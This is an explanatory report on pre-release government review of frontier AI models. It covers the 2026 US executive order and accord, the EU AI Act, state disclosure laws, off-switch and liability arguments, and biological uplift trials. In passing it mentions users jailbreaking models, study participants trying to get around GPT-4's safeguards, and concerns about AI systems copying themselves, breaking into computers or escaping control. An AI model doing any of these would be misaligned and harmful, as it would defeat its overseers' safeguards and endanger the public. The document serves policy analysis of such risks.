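# Government Review of AI Models Before Release, and the Controversy over Prior Restraint

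## What AI review bodies and testing rules are

An AI review body is a council, agency or institute that checks whether AI models are dangerous. Only a few can stop a release. A testing mandate is a legal duty on a developer to have a model tested before releasing it. Both exist because people worry that a model might help someone break into computer systems or make a chemical or biological weapon, or that a model running as an agent (a program that takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions) might do damage without being told to. By December 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several American states had all adopted some form of oversight, though its legal force varied widely.

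### Four powers

People who argue about an "AI safety council" often have different institutions in mind, because the phrase covers four separate powers: testing models, requiring disclosure, giving advice and blocking releases.

A body that can test models gets access to a model, usually before the public does, and tries to make it do dangerous things. Governments have some advantages in this work. OpenAI's policy paper *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists several that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defence against weapons of mass destruction and secure computing environments. But testing alone does not change a release, because the developer decides what to do about the results.

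Disclosure rules work without officials examining the model. A law can require a developer to publish its safety plan or report accidents, and leave outsiders to judge the information.

Advisory bodies write reports and guidance. The clearest current example is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report to the president, and its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. The group can only recommend such a duty. Agencies also advise through technical guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*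 describes ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies issued for cases where an AI agent acts without instruction during training or testing.

Blocking power is legal authority to delay, forbid or withdraw a release. It is usually compared to the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before it can be sold. Some Trump administration officials publicly spoke of an "FDA for AI" in the spring of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. However, the order Trump eventually signed rules out that approach.

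A law could require every developer to submit to a test without giving the government the power to block the release of a model that does badly on it. Much of the controversy is over this power to block, because it comes closest to what lawyers call prior restraint.

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts view prior restraints with far more suspicion than later punishment, so if releasing a model counts as expression, a power to block releases would be much harder to defend in court than a power to test or advise.

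### Models, weights and copies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Officials writing rules need a more precise cutoff, and they have chosen different ones. California's statute defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. The American order of June 2026 has no computing threshold and instead uses a classified scale of how capable a model is at cyber operations.

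An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so how it is released matters at least as much as when.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it remotely. The provider can watch for misuse, add filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Users still find jailbreaks (ways to get answers that the safeguards are meant to block), but the provider can respond once it discovers one.

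An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. If the developer later removes the file from its website, people who have already downloaded it can still run, alter and share their copies.

An "off switch" here means any way for an operator or a government to stop a running model or cut off access to it. Such a switch exists for hosted models but is much weaker for open-weight ones.

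### The dispute

Sceptics of review bodies make a claim that comes apart into three premises:

1. An off switch exists. The company that runs a model can stop running it, and a government can order the company to do so.
2. The information is legal to obtain. Whatever a chatbot tells a user about chemistry or computer security already sits in libraries, journals and search results.
3. So a council has nothing left to decide. If a model misbehaves, someone turns it off, and if it only repeats lawful knowledge, there was nothing to forbid.

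The opposing claim answers each of these:

1. The off switch may be missing, or come too late. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a hosted one may do its damage before anyone notices.
2. Legal information is not the whole of the danger. A model may assemble scattered facts, correct a novice's mistakes, or carry out an attack itself.
3. So a council has something to decide that cannot wait: whether a particular model, with its particular safeguards, should go out at all.

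The sceptics' third premise is a conclusion that depends on both of the others. Their second premise concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, books and other tools. Experiments can partly test that premise. Evidence on whether off switches work in time would come from incidents.

Someone who fully accepts the opposing claim still has to choose among the four powers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants mandatory government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he told an audience in November 2026 that it was very important to be "looking at these models before they're deployed". But officials can review a model and still leave the final decision to the company, which is roughly the position American federal policy has taken, at least on paper.

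### The American order of 2 June 2026

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending government computers. In Section 3, the part on new models, Trump gave several departments 60 days to do two jobs.

One job was to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The other job was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

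The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to those other trusted partners, not before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage may last, so the gap between giving the government a model and releasing it to the public could be much longer than a month. The signed version is still milder than an earlier draft, in which the requested period was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

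Supporters of light regulation rely on section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Agencies still keep the powers they hold under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. This mattered in 2026, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (discussed below).

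Lawyers who advise the companies have been cautious about how voluntary the framework is in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but they warn that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), expects that voluntary frameworks with broad participation will tend to become the standard that everyone has to meet. The firm also notes that the threshold is secret, so developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses it, and the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

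The framework is hard to assess because the White House kept it private. A White House official told reporters that it was finished on schedule by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the document was still unpublished. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Under such a system, no law requires permission to release a model, but developers in practice wait for it. Conner's label may well be right, but it describes how companies behave and can't be confirmed from the order, which gives no official the power to refuse permission.

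### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Four months later Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The wording, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

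- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

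No government body tests anything under the accord. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that companies don't have to publish their audit results and face no penalty for falling short. On legislation, the signatories said only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, places the accord in a series of similar agreements going back to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

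After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees are also to aim for a first compliance review by 31 January.

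The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is generally wary of regulation in advance, likes the accord's flexibility, especially that companies may choose auditors who have no government licence. It also raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business conduct, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But it objects that the accord leaves the government's role undefined. The accord doesn't limit what officials may do to a company that falls short, and it doesn't bind a new laboratory that never signed.

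### Britain, the European Union and the states

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with leading developers. Levi and colleagues think this gives government a more institutionalised role than the American framework does, although the institute has no legal power to demand a model or hold back its release.

The EU has gone furthest, with an AI Act that places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models carry systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour). Providers do not need a licence before release, but the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and demand the access to do so (Article 92), request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article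 93), and fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). This is blocking power in the sense used here, though the Act is designed for using it on models already on the market. Recalling an open-weight model would be difficult because other people may already have copies.

American state legislatures have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of deployment, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that because companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, the state trusts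 them to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The hope is that the resulting evidence will let legislators write better rules later.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Crowell & Moring report that Illinois adds safety audits and that California has recently created a process for validating AI auditors.

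The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Regime | Legal force | Who tests | When | Can anyone block a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not under the order; other laws still apply |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | The company and an auditor it hires | During training and deployment | No |
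| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | The institute | Before release | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The provider; the Commission may run its own evaluation | Provider before and after release; Commission mainly after | No licence needed, but the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | The developer, which must disclose its assessments | Report due by the day of deployment | No approval step |
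| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | The developer, on a model similar to California's | Disclosure duties begin in 2027 | No approval step |
| Illinois law | Enacted | The developer, with safety audits | Disclosure and audits | Follows California's approach, which has no approval step |

The bill that Gottheimer introduced in Congress in November 2026 would make NSA review compulsory and generally tie deployment to the agency's recommendations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group called for government authority to halt the riskiest deployments, but neither proposal is law.

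## The reasoning for and against review before release

Reviewing a model before release takes time and money, and it produces information about what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In decision theory, the standard measure of that information's value is how much better things would go, on average, if people had it before choosing than if they chose without it. If no possible result would change what anyone does, the information has no value, however accurate the test.

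A review before release is worth having only if some result would lead somebody to act differently, and if acting then would prevent harm that acting later would not.

People other than officials can act on a test's results. A developer might fix the problem or offer the model only as a hosted service, and a bank that hears about a model's hacking skills might patch its software before the release. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi observed in the spring of 2026 that tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models under voluntary agreements, had so far carried no consequences. The tests may still be useful because a developer can act on the results, but their value then depends on the developer's willingness to do so. A developer bears much of the cost of a delay, but most of the harm a model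 does falls on other people, so the developer and the public may want different responses to the same result.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether review should include the power to block a deployment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a deployment, while Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or reverse one.

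### When an off switch is enough

The "just unplug it" argument is right for some models, but people who worry about AI have been answering it for years. *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk from late 2023, describes a 2017 paper as largely a response to people who saw no safety problem because machines have off switches.

An off switch makes review before release unnecessary if someone notices the harm in time to stop it, the switch reaches every running copy of the model, and someone can undo or at least pay for the damage already done. A hosted chatbot that gives shoppers the wrong refund policy meets all three conditions, because customers complain, the company withdraws the chatbot, and the shoppers get their money. So a council would not need to spend a month examining that chatbot first.

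An operator can easily shut down a model too late to prevent harm. If harm builds up evenly over 50 days, stopping the model on day 10 averts 80% of it, but stopping it averts none if the same harm takes one afternoon and nobody notices until the evening. Monitoring shortens the delay, but attackers have a strong incentive to hide what they are doing.

If a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a model, as with open weights, it cannot reverse the release, and information that arrives afterwards is far less useful. If the damage is permanent, withdrawing every copy quickly still comes too late for the first victims, and users keep any instructions they have already saved.

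Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on how people can keep control of AI systems, proposed making the off switch a legal requirement in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. A provider would need a "demonstrably effective" way to shut down a system and any copies or active systems derived from it, and would have to do so after detecting conditions such as self-replication. It is hard to see how a developer who publishes weights could comply. A developer that hosts its model might be able to, but someone would still have to check the demonstration, preferably before release, so anyone who relies on an off switch has a reason to want it tested.

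In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, an economist proposes a legal off switch instead of a technical one. A national registry would hold confidential information on each frontier model, and Congress or another legislature would make it illegal to sell, buy or give away the use of an unregistered one. Officials could refuse to register a model or remove it later. Banks and customers would do much of the enforcement, much as employers now check work visas. This would cut off a developer's revenue and so its incentive to invest. It would not stop people from using copies they already had, and the economist accepts that cheating and black markets would survive. The proposal also requires an agency to keep the register, and that agency would be a kind of review body.

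### When the information was already available

The sceptics' other premise is that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing this. It compares what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do with existing tools, given the defences already in place. Without that comparison, a frightening answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that the model adds risk.

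The premise holds fully when a model adds nothing to what a determined person could find and use. Someone may find every fact a project needs in a library and still be unable to use them, because they don't know which facts matter or why the last attempt failed. A model that explains the failure adds something, even if every sentence it produces is lawful and public.

Russell told the senators about an experiment with students at MIT. Within an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to generate them and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. This is alarming, but Russell doesn't report how far the students would have got with a search engine, so the example doesn't show how much the chatbots added. In his other example, researchers repurposed an AI system built for drug discovery, and in under six hours it proposed forty thousand molecules that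 it predicted to be highly toxic. The premise that such information is already available fits this example less well, because new candidate molecules can't be looked up in a library, although a predicted molecule is a long way from a working weapon.

Some critics of review accept that models can add risk. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article by Daniel Castro for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that advanced AI did not create insecure computer systems but "changed the economics of exploiting them". Cheaper attacks are a marginal risk, meaning one that models add to existing risks, but Castro argues that the right remedy is better security.

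The two premises also depend on each other. A switch cannot take back information that users already have, so the sceptic needs that information to be harmless. The argument that information is lawful does not cover a model that breaks into a computer by itself, so in that case the sceptic needs the switch to work. If either premise has a gap, some harm remains that a review might prevent.

### A worked example

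Suppose, using invented figures, that developers are about to release 100 models, and two of them each have a defect that would cause $1 billion of harm. The developers find and fix one on their own. A reviewer would have a 50% chance of catching the other. If it is released, the off switch prevents 80% of the harm, leaving $200 million.

Review therefore has an even chance of preventing $200 million of harm, an expected saving of $100 million. The reviewer has to examine all 100 models to find the bad one, so the expected saving is $1 million per model. If each review delays a release by 30 days, review is worthwhile only when the delay costs less than about $33,000 a day.

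Without the switch, the defective model does its full $1 billion of harm. An even chance of preventing that harm is worth $500 million, and the saving rises to $5 million per model. The 30-day delay is worthwhile if it costs less than about $167,000 a day.

As a formula, the saving per model is:

share of models still defective × chance the reviewer catches the defect × share of the harm the switch misses × harm the model adds

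With the switch, that is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $1 million. The table changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Saving per model | Most a 30-day delay can cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch averts 80% of the harm | $1 million | about $33,000 |
| No working switch | $5 million | about $167,000 |
| Switch works; 90% of the harm would have happened without the model | $100,000 | about $3,300 |
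| Switch works; reviewer never finds what the developer missed | $0 | $0 |
| Switch works; harm is $30 billion | $30 million | $1 million |
| No working switch; harm is $30 billion | $150 million | $5 million |

These thresholds are low for a successful commercial product. A model that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day. A delay would cost less than that, because customers could keep using the previous model, but it could easily cost more than $167,000. With harms of $1 billion, a month's wait for every model looks hard to justify even without a switch. Review makes more sense if the possible harm is much larger, or if the testing overlaps with work the developer has to do anyway. There is some encouragement on the overlap, since thezvi maintains that CAISI's testing has not appreciably slowed releases. In the first row, a review that added a single day could cost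 up to $1 million and still break even.

The reviewer's 50% catch rate may also be too high, because it applies only to defects that the developer's own tests missed, which are probably harder to find. A reviewer who repeats those tests will tend to miss the same defects.

The example leaves out sound models that are blocked by mistake. If the reviewer also held back two of these, at a cost of $50 million each, that would wipe out the $100 million gain. The example also leaves out anything useful the delayed models would have done, including finding flaws for defenders to fix. But it omits a benefit of review too, since some developers take more care when they know a review is coming.

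The average loss is also a poor measure of harms too large for anyone to compensate, because a society may reasonably give up more than that amount to avoid a disaster from which it could not recover. The formula is of little help when the harm is human extinction, since almost any probability above zero will justify almost any delay, and the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

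### Making developers pay afterwards

A government that wants safer models doesn't have to inspect them. It can let developers release what they like and make them pay for the damage. The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, shows why this can work. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and *h* the harm. Society wants to minimise the total:

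*x* + *p(x)h*

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm from any accident it causes, even if it was not careless. Its expected cost is then also *x* + *p(x)h*, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is best for everyone, and no official needs to know how the product works.

That is an attractive result, and it relies on some demanding assumptions. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that decide whether liability or regulation in advance is the better tool:

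- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it;
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to administer.

Differences in knowledge mostly favour leaving the decision to AI developers, who know how they trained a model and what their own tests found. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for binding regulation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but concedes that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated economic trade-offs. He would see this problem from the company's side. But governments have knowledge of their own, such as classified intelligence about attackers. Shavell adds that regulation may have the advantage when it takes state effort to discover that harm has occurred or where it came from, as could well be the case with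 a covert cyberattack.

For the worst harms, developers' limited ability to pay is a strong argument for review before release. A company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer with $10 billion in assets could cause $1 trillion of harm, a rational developer will take only as much care as it would if the harm were $10 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell lists safety regulation among the responses to it. Insurance might help, but insurers' funds are limited too.

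The chance of escaping a lawsuit makes matters worse. If victims can trace only one in ten harms to the company responsible, courts would have to award ten times the damage in those cases to keep the incentive right. In general, if a company that causes harm *h* has probability *q* of being held liable, damages have to rise to *h*/*q*. For a very large harm, that sum would exceed what the company can pay. Tracing will often be difficult with AI. Someone who uses an open-weight model on a private computer leaves the developer no record of it. A developer facing a lawsuit can also argue that the attacker would have managed with a search engine, and a jury would then have to decide the model's marginal risk.

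Liability may cost less to administer than review, because courts spend money only after harm has happened, while a reviewer spends it on every model. But court cases are expensive, and the estimates Shavell cites put their cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Few companies build frontier models, so reviewers' salaries would be a modest expense. The cost of delay is likely to be much larger, but it isn't an administrative cost.

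In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell concludes that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health and the environment. His reasoning seems to favor liability for some AI harms and regulation for others. When a chatbot defames someone, the victim usually knows what was said and which company's product said it, and the company can pay, so courts can handle the case. By this standard, Russell's view that a system that defames real people should come off the market looks excessive. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, however, victims would have trouble both tracing the harm to the model and collecting damages from its developer.

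Another weakness of negligence law, the more common form of liability, is that a company pays only if it took too little care, and courts judging care don't usually consider how much of the activity there should have been. Shavell gives research and development as an example of something that is hard to include in the standard of care. A court could more easily decide that a developer tested its model badly than that a carefully tested model was too dangerous to build.

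Governments can use both review before release and liability for harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that combining regulation with liability is generally an advantage, since regulators don't know enough to get the rules exactly right. A developer could pass a review and still have to pay for harm its model caused.

Regulation might even encourage innovation in some circumstances. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable lawsuits can deter firms from useful work. Society may then benefit from finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting safety standards accordingly. This depends on the standards being more predictable than the courts, and it is not clear that a secret threshold, such as the one in the American framework,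 would be.

### The wider case against review

Castro wants CAISI to keep testing models and wants Congress to give it more money. Turner Loesel also supports continued testing by CAISI in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), an article for the James Madison Institute. But both object to making developers wait for permission to release their models.

Castro worries about delay. Developers often measure a model's development in months, while he says the Federal Aviation Administration's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The comparison is a poor guide to what developers face now, because the American framework of 2026 allows the government up to 30 days. It is a fairer reply to Amodei, who chose the aviation regulator as his model. Amodei himself complains that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he wants faster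 approval for medicines developed with AI. He treats AI models differently because he thinks they are more dangerous, but that doesn't explain why their regulator would work any faster.

Rules in one country may also do little good if other countries don't adopt them. Castro expects foreign developers to keep releasing powerful open-weight models, so the rules would burden American companies while attackers downloaded similar models from abroad. This is another form of the marginal-risk argument, and its strength depends on how far behind the foreign models are. Blocking an American release achieves very little if an equivalent is already online, but it gives defenders six months to prepare if the equivalent is six months away.

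The advantage to large companies is harder to judge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. A review costs roughly the same for any developer, so it hurts a small one more. Amodei would apply the tests only above a threshold of computing power, which spares most small companies. But a new company that tried to compete at the frontier would cross the threshold too, perhaps before it had enough revenue to keep operating during a long review. Castro also expects laboratories to compete on their standing with regulators as well as on technical merit.

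Loesel mainly fears political abuse, and his example is China. Its government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. Officials had designed this as a light requirement that applied after deployment. According to Loesel, they then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing. China's government already controlled what people could publish, so the same change isn't inevitable in the United States. But the mechanism Loesel describes doesn't require a one-party state, because officials who can block a company's revenue can make demands of it. They might demand safeguards against cyberweapons and later, under another president, an explanation of why a model disagrees with federal policy.

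The speaker in *Building an Off Switch for AI* recommends a similar path. Registration would start with simple disclosure, and the agency would add required tests as it learned more, until the system became a licensing regime. Loesel and the speaker agree that registration could lead to licensing, but disagree about whether that is desirable.

But the danger exists even without a law. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The White House told it not to, and Anthropic complied. thezvi doubts that the government had clear legal authority, and cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson's warning that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least give a company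 grounds to challenge a decision. Loesel's objection is strongest against a broad power to block releases, and much weaker against a narrow one that replaces informal pressure.

Reviewing models at release could also encourage companies to keep dangerous ones in-house for longer. A developer that expects a slow review can keep using its newest model internally, where outsiders know less about it and have less chance to find its faults. The logic is sound, though how often this would happen is an empirical question. It is awkward for advocates of review because some of the dangers that worry them could arise inside the company before release, including two of the four risks on Amodei's list, loss of control and AI systems that automate AI research.

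### The case for review

The academic case for regulation in advance owes much to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung and colleagues. They argue that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that its capabilities can spread widely. These problems make it harder to rely on shutting a model down after release, because nobody is watching for an ability that nobody expected, safeguards fail while the model is in use, and copies end up out of reach. Their proposals include safety standards, risk assessments before deployment, registration and reporting, and a way to make developers comply.

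Russell told the senators that in other fields, including nuclear power, aviation, medicine and even sandwiches, a provider has to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. He would apply the same rule to AI developers, and if they can't meet it, "so be it". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has a large effect when evidence is scarce. An uncertain result would then delay release, whereas it would allow release if a reviewer had to prove the model dangerous.

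Russell doesn't think licensing has to be onerous. He notes that American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, yet around 50,000 new restaurants open every year. But restaurant inspectors know what violations to look for, whereas Russell admits that nobody can yet write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that threaten human existence. He proposes first prohibiting behaviour that a developer should be able to rule out, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. He calls such rules necessary but not sufficient for safety. They would also push developers to learn how to control their models, a benefit that the worked example does not include.

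Amodei reached a similar position later and by a different route. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, and Anthropic supported transparency laws while it waited for better evidence. He thinks that Mythos Preview supplied the evidence for cybersecurity, and that biological risks may soon follow. He now wants a law under which:

- a qualified third party tests every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three;
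- the government can block or deter a deployment that presents unacceptable risks in those areas, and only those;
- safeguards protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions;
- developers protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Limiting the power to four named risks answers Loesel, since an official could not lawfully delay a model over its opinions. That limit might not stop a determined president, however, and the essay does not describe its safeguards against favouritism in detail.

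Amodei has an obvious commercial interest in the rules, although the proposal would also give the government power over his company's products. Some of his most useful evidence supports the sceptics. Anthropic has tried fixed lists of safety requirements in its voluntary policies, and he reports that minor requirements can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can then rewrite its policy, but a government reviewer working from a statute might have to keep checking the wrong things until the legislature changed the law.

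## Experiments on whether AI adds to information already available

The sceptics' second premise is that a model only gives people information they could legally obtain anyway. But finding information, understanding it and using it are different achievements. Anyone can find a croissant recipe in seconds. Understanding it means knowing why the butter has to stay cold and what has gone wrong when it leaks. Using it takes a kitchen and, usually, several failed attempts.

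Legal availability guarantees at most that people can find the information. A model could still help them understand or use it. Researchers have run experiments on finding, understanding and using information, and much of the apparent disagreement between their results comes from measuring different abilities.

### How the trials work

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a model adds. In the usual trial, they split volunteers into two groups. One may use the internet but no AI tools, while the other may use the internet and one or more models. Everyone does the same tasks, and graders score the results without knowing who had a model. The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of marginal risk.

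Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the trials use substitutes such as written answers, hypothetical plans, or laboratory work that requires similar skills. Most of the trials concern biology, and they have little bearing on hacking, where a model can do the work itself.

A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so researchers often report a 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. When they express the effect as a ratio, 1 means the model made no difference. If the interval includes 1, the trial has not established whether the model helped.

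### The trials of January 2024

Two early studies came out in the same month, and both mainly tested whether people could find information and write it up.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked teams to plan a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with the internet alone. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes 15 teams of three people working on four scenarios. In each scenario, two teams had chatbots, each a different one, so the comparison rested on very few teams.

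*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a later Amazon study, gives RAND's p-value as 0.64. This means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND found 64% of the time. With so few teams, a helpful chatbot might also have produced this result. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the RAND researchers acknowledged that their results were sensitive to who was on each team. Walsh thinks RAND may have overstated its broader conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the teams only wrote plans.

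OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Each person did five research tasks on different stages of creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

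The correction guards against the false "effects" that turn up by chance when researchers make many comparisons, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI says a single test of total accuracy would have been statistically significant, and notes that in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects even without the correction. The experts' bigger gain is hard to interpret because they used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

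The trial supports the sceptics' claim that people can find dangerous information without AI. Participants had little trouble doing so, and OpenAI concluded that step-by-step methods were already "just a quick internet search away". OpenAI also noted that bioterrorism has been rare, and inferred that the real obstacle is more likely to be a lack of laboratory access or expertise. If so, the easy availability of information is weak evidence that models are harmless, because they would still be dangerous if they could supply the missing expertise.

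### Anthropic's planning trial of 2025

The next notable trial affected how Anthropic released a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Claude Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than both Google search and earlier models.

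Groups of this size can't support a precise estimate, and a good plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like Anthropic's measure the danger of amateurs developing weapons at all. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections as a precaution, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company had not determined whether the model required those protections.

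This inconclusive result helped to change what the developer did, so such results can have value in the decision-theoretic sense. But such trials were voluntary, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed none for six other developers. OpenAI was one of the six, so the list evidently left out the older GPT-4 study.

### Working things out on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. In the study, 57 biology novices tried to solve difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models did better on seven of the eight problem sets.

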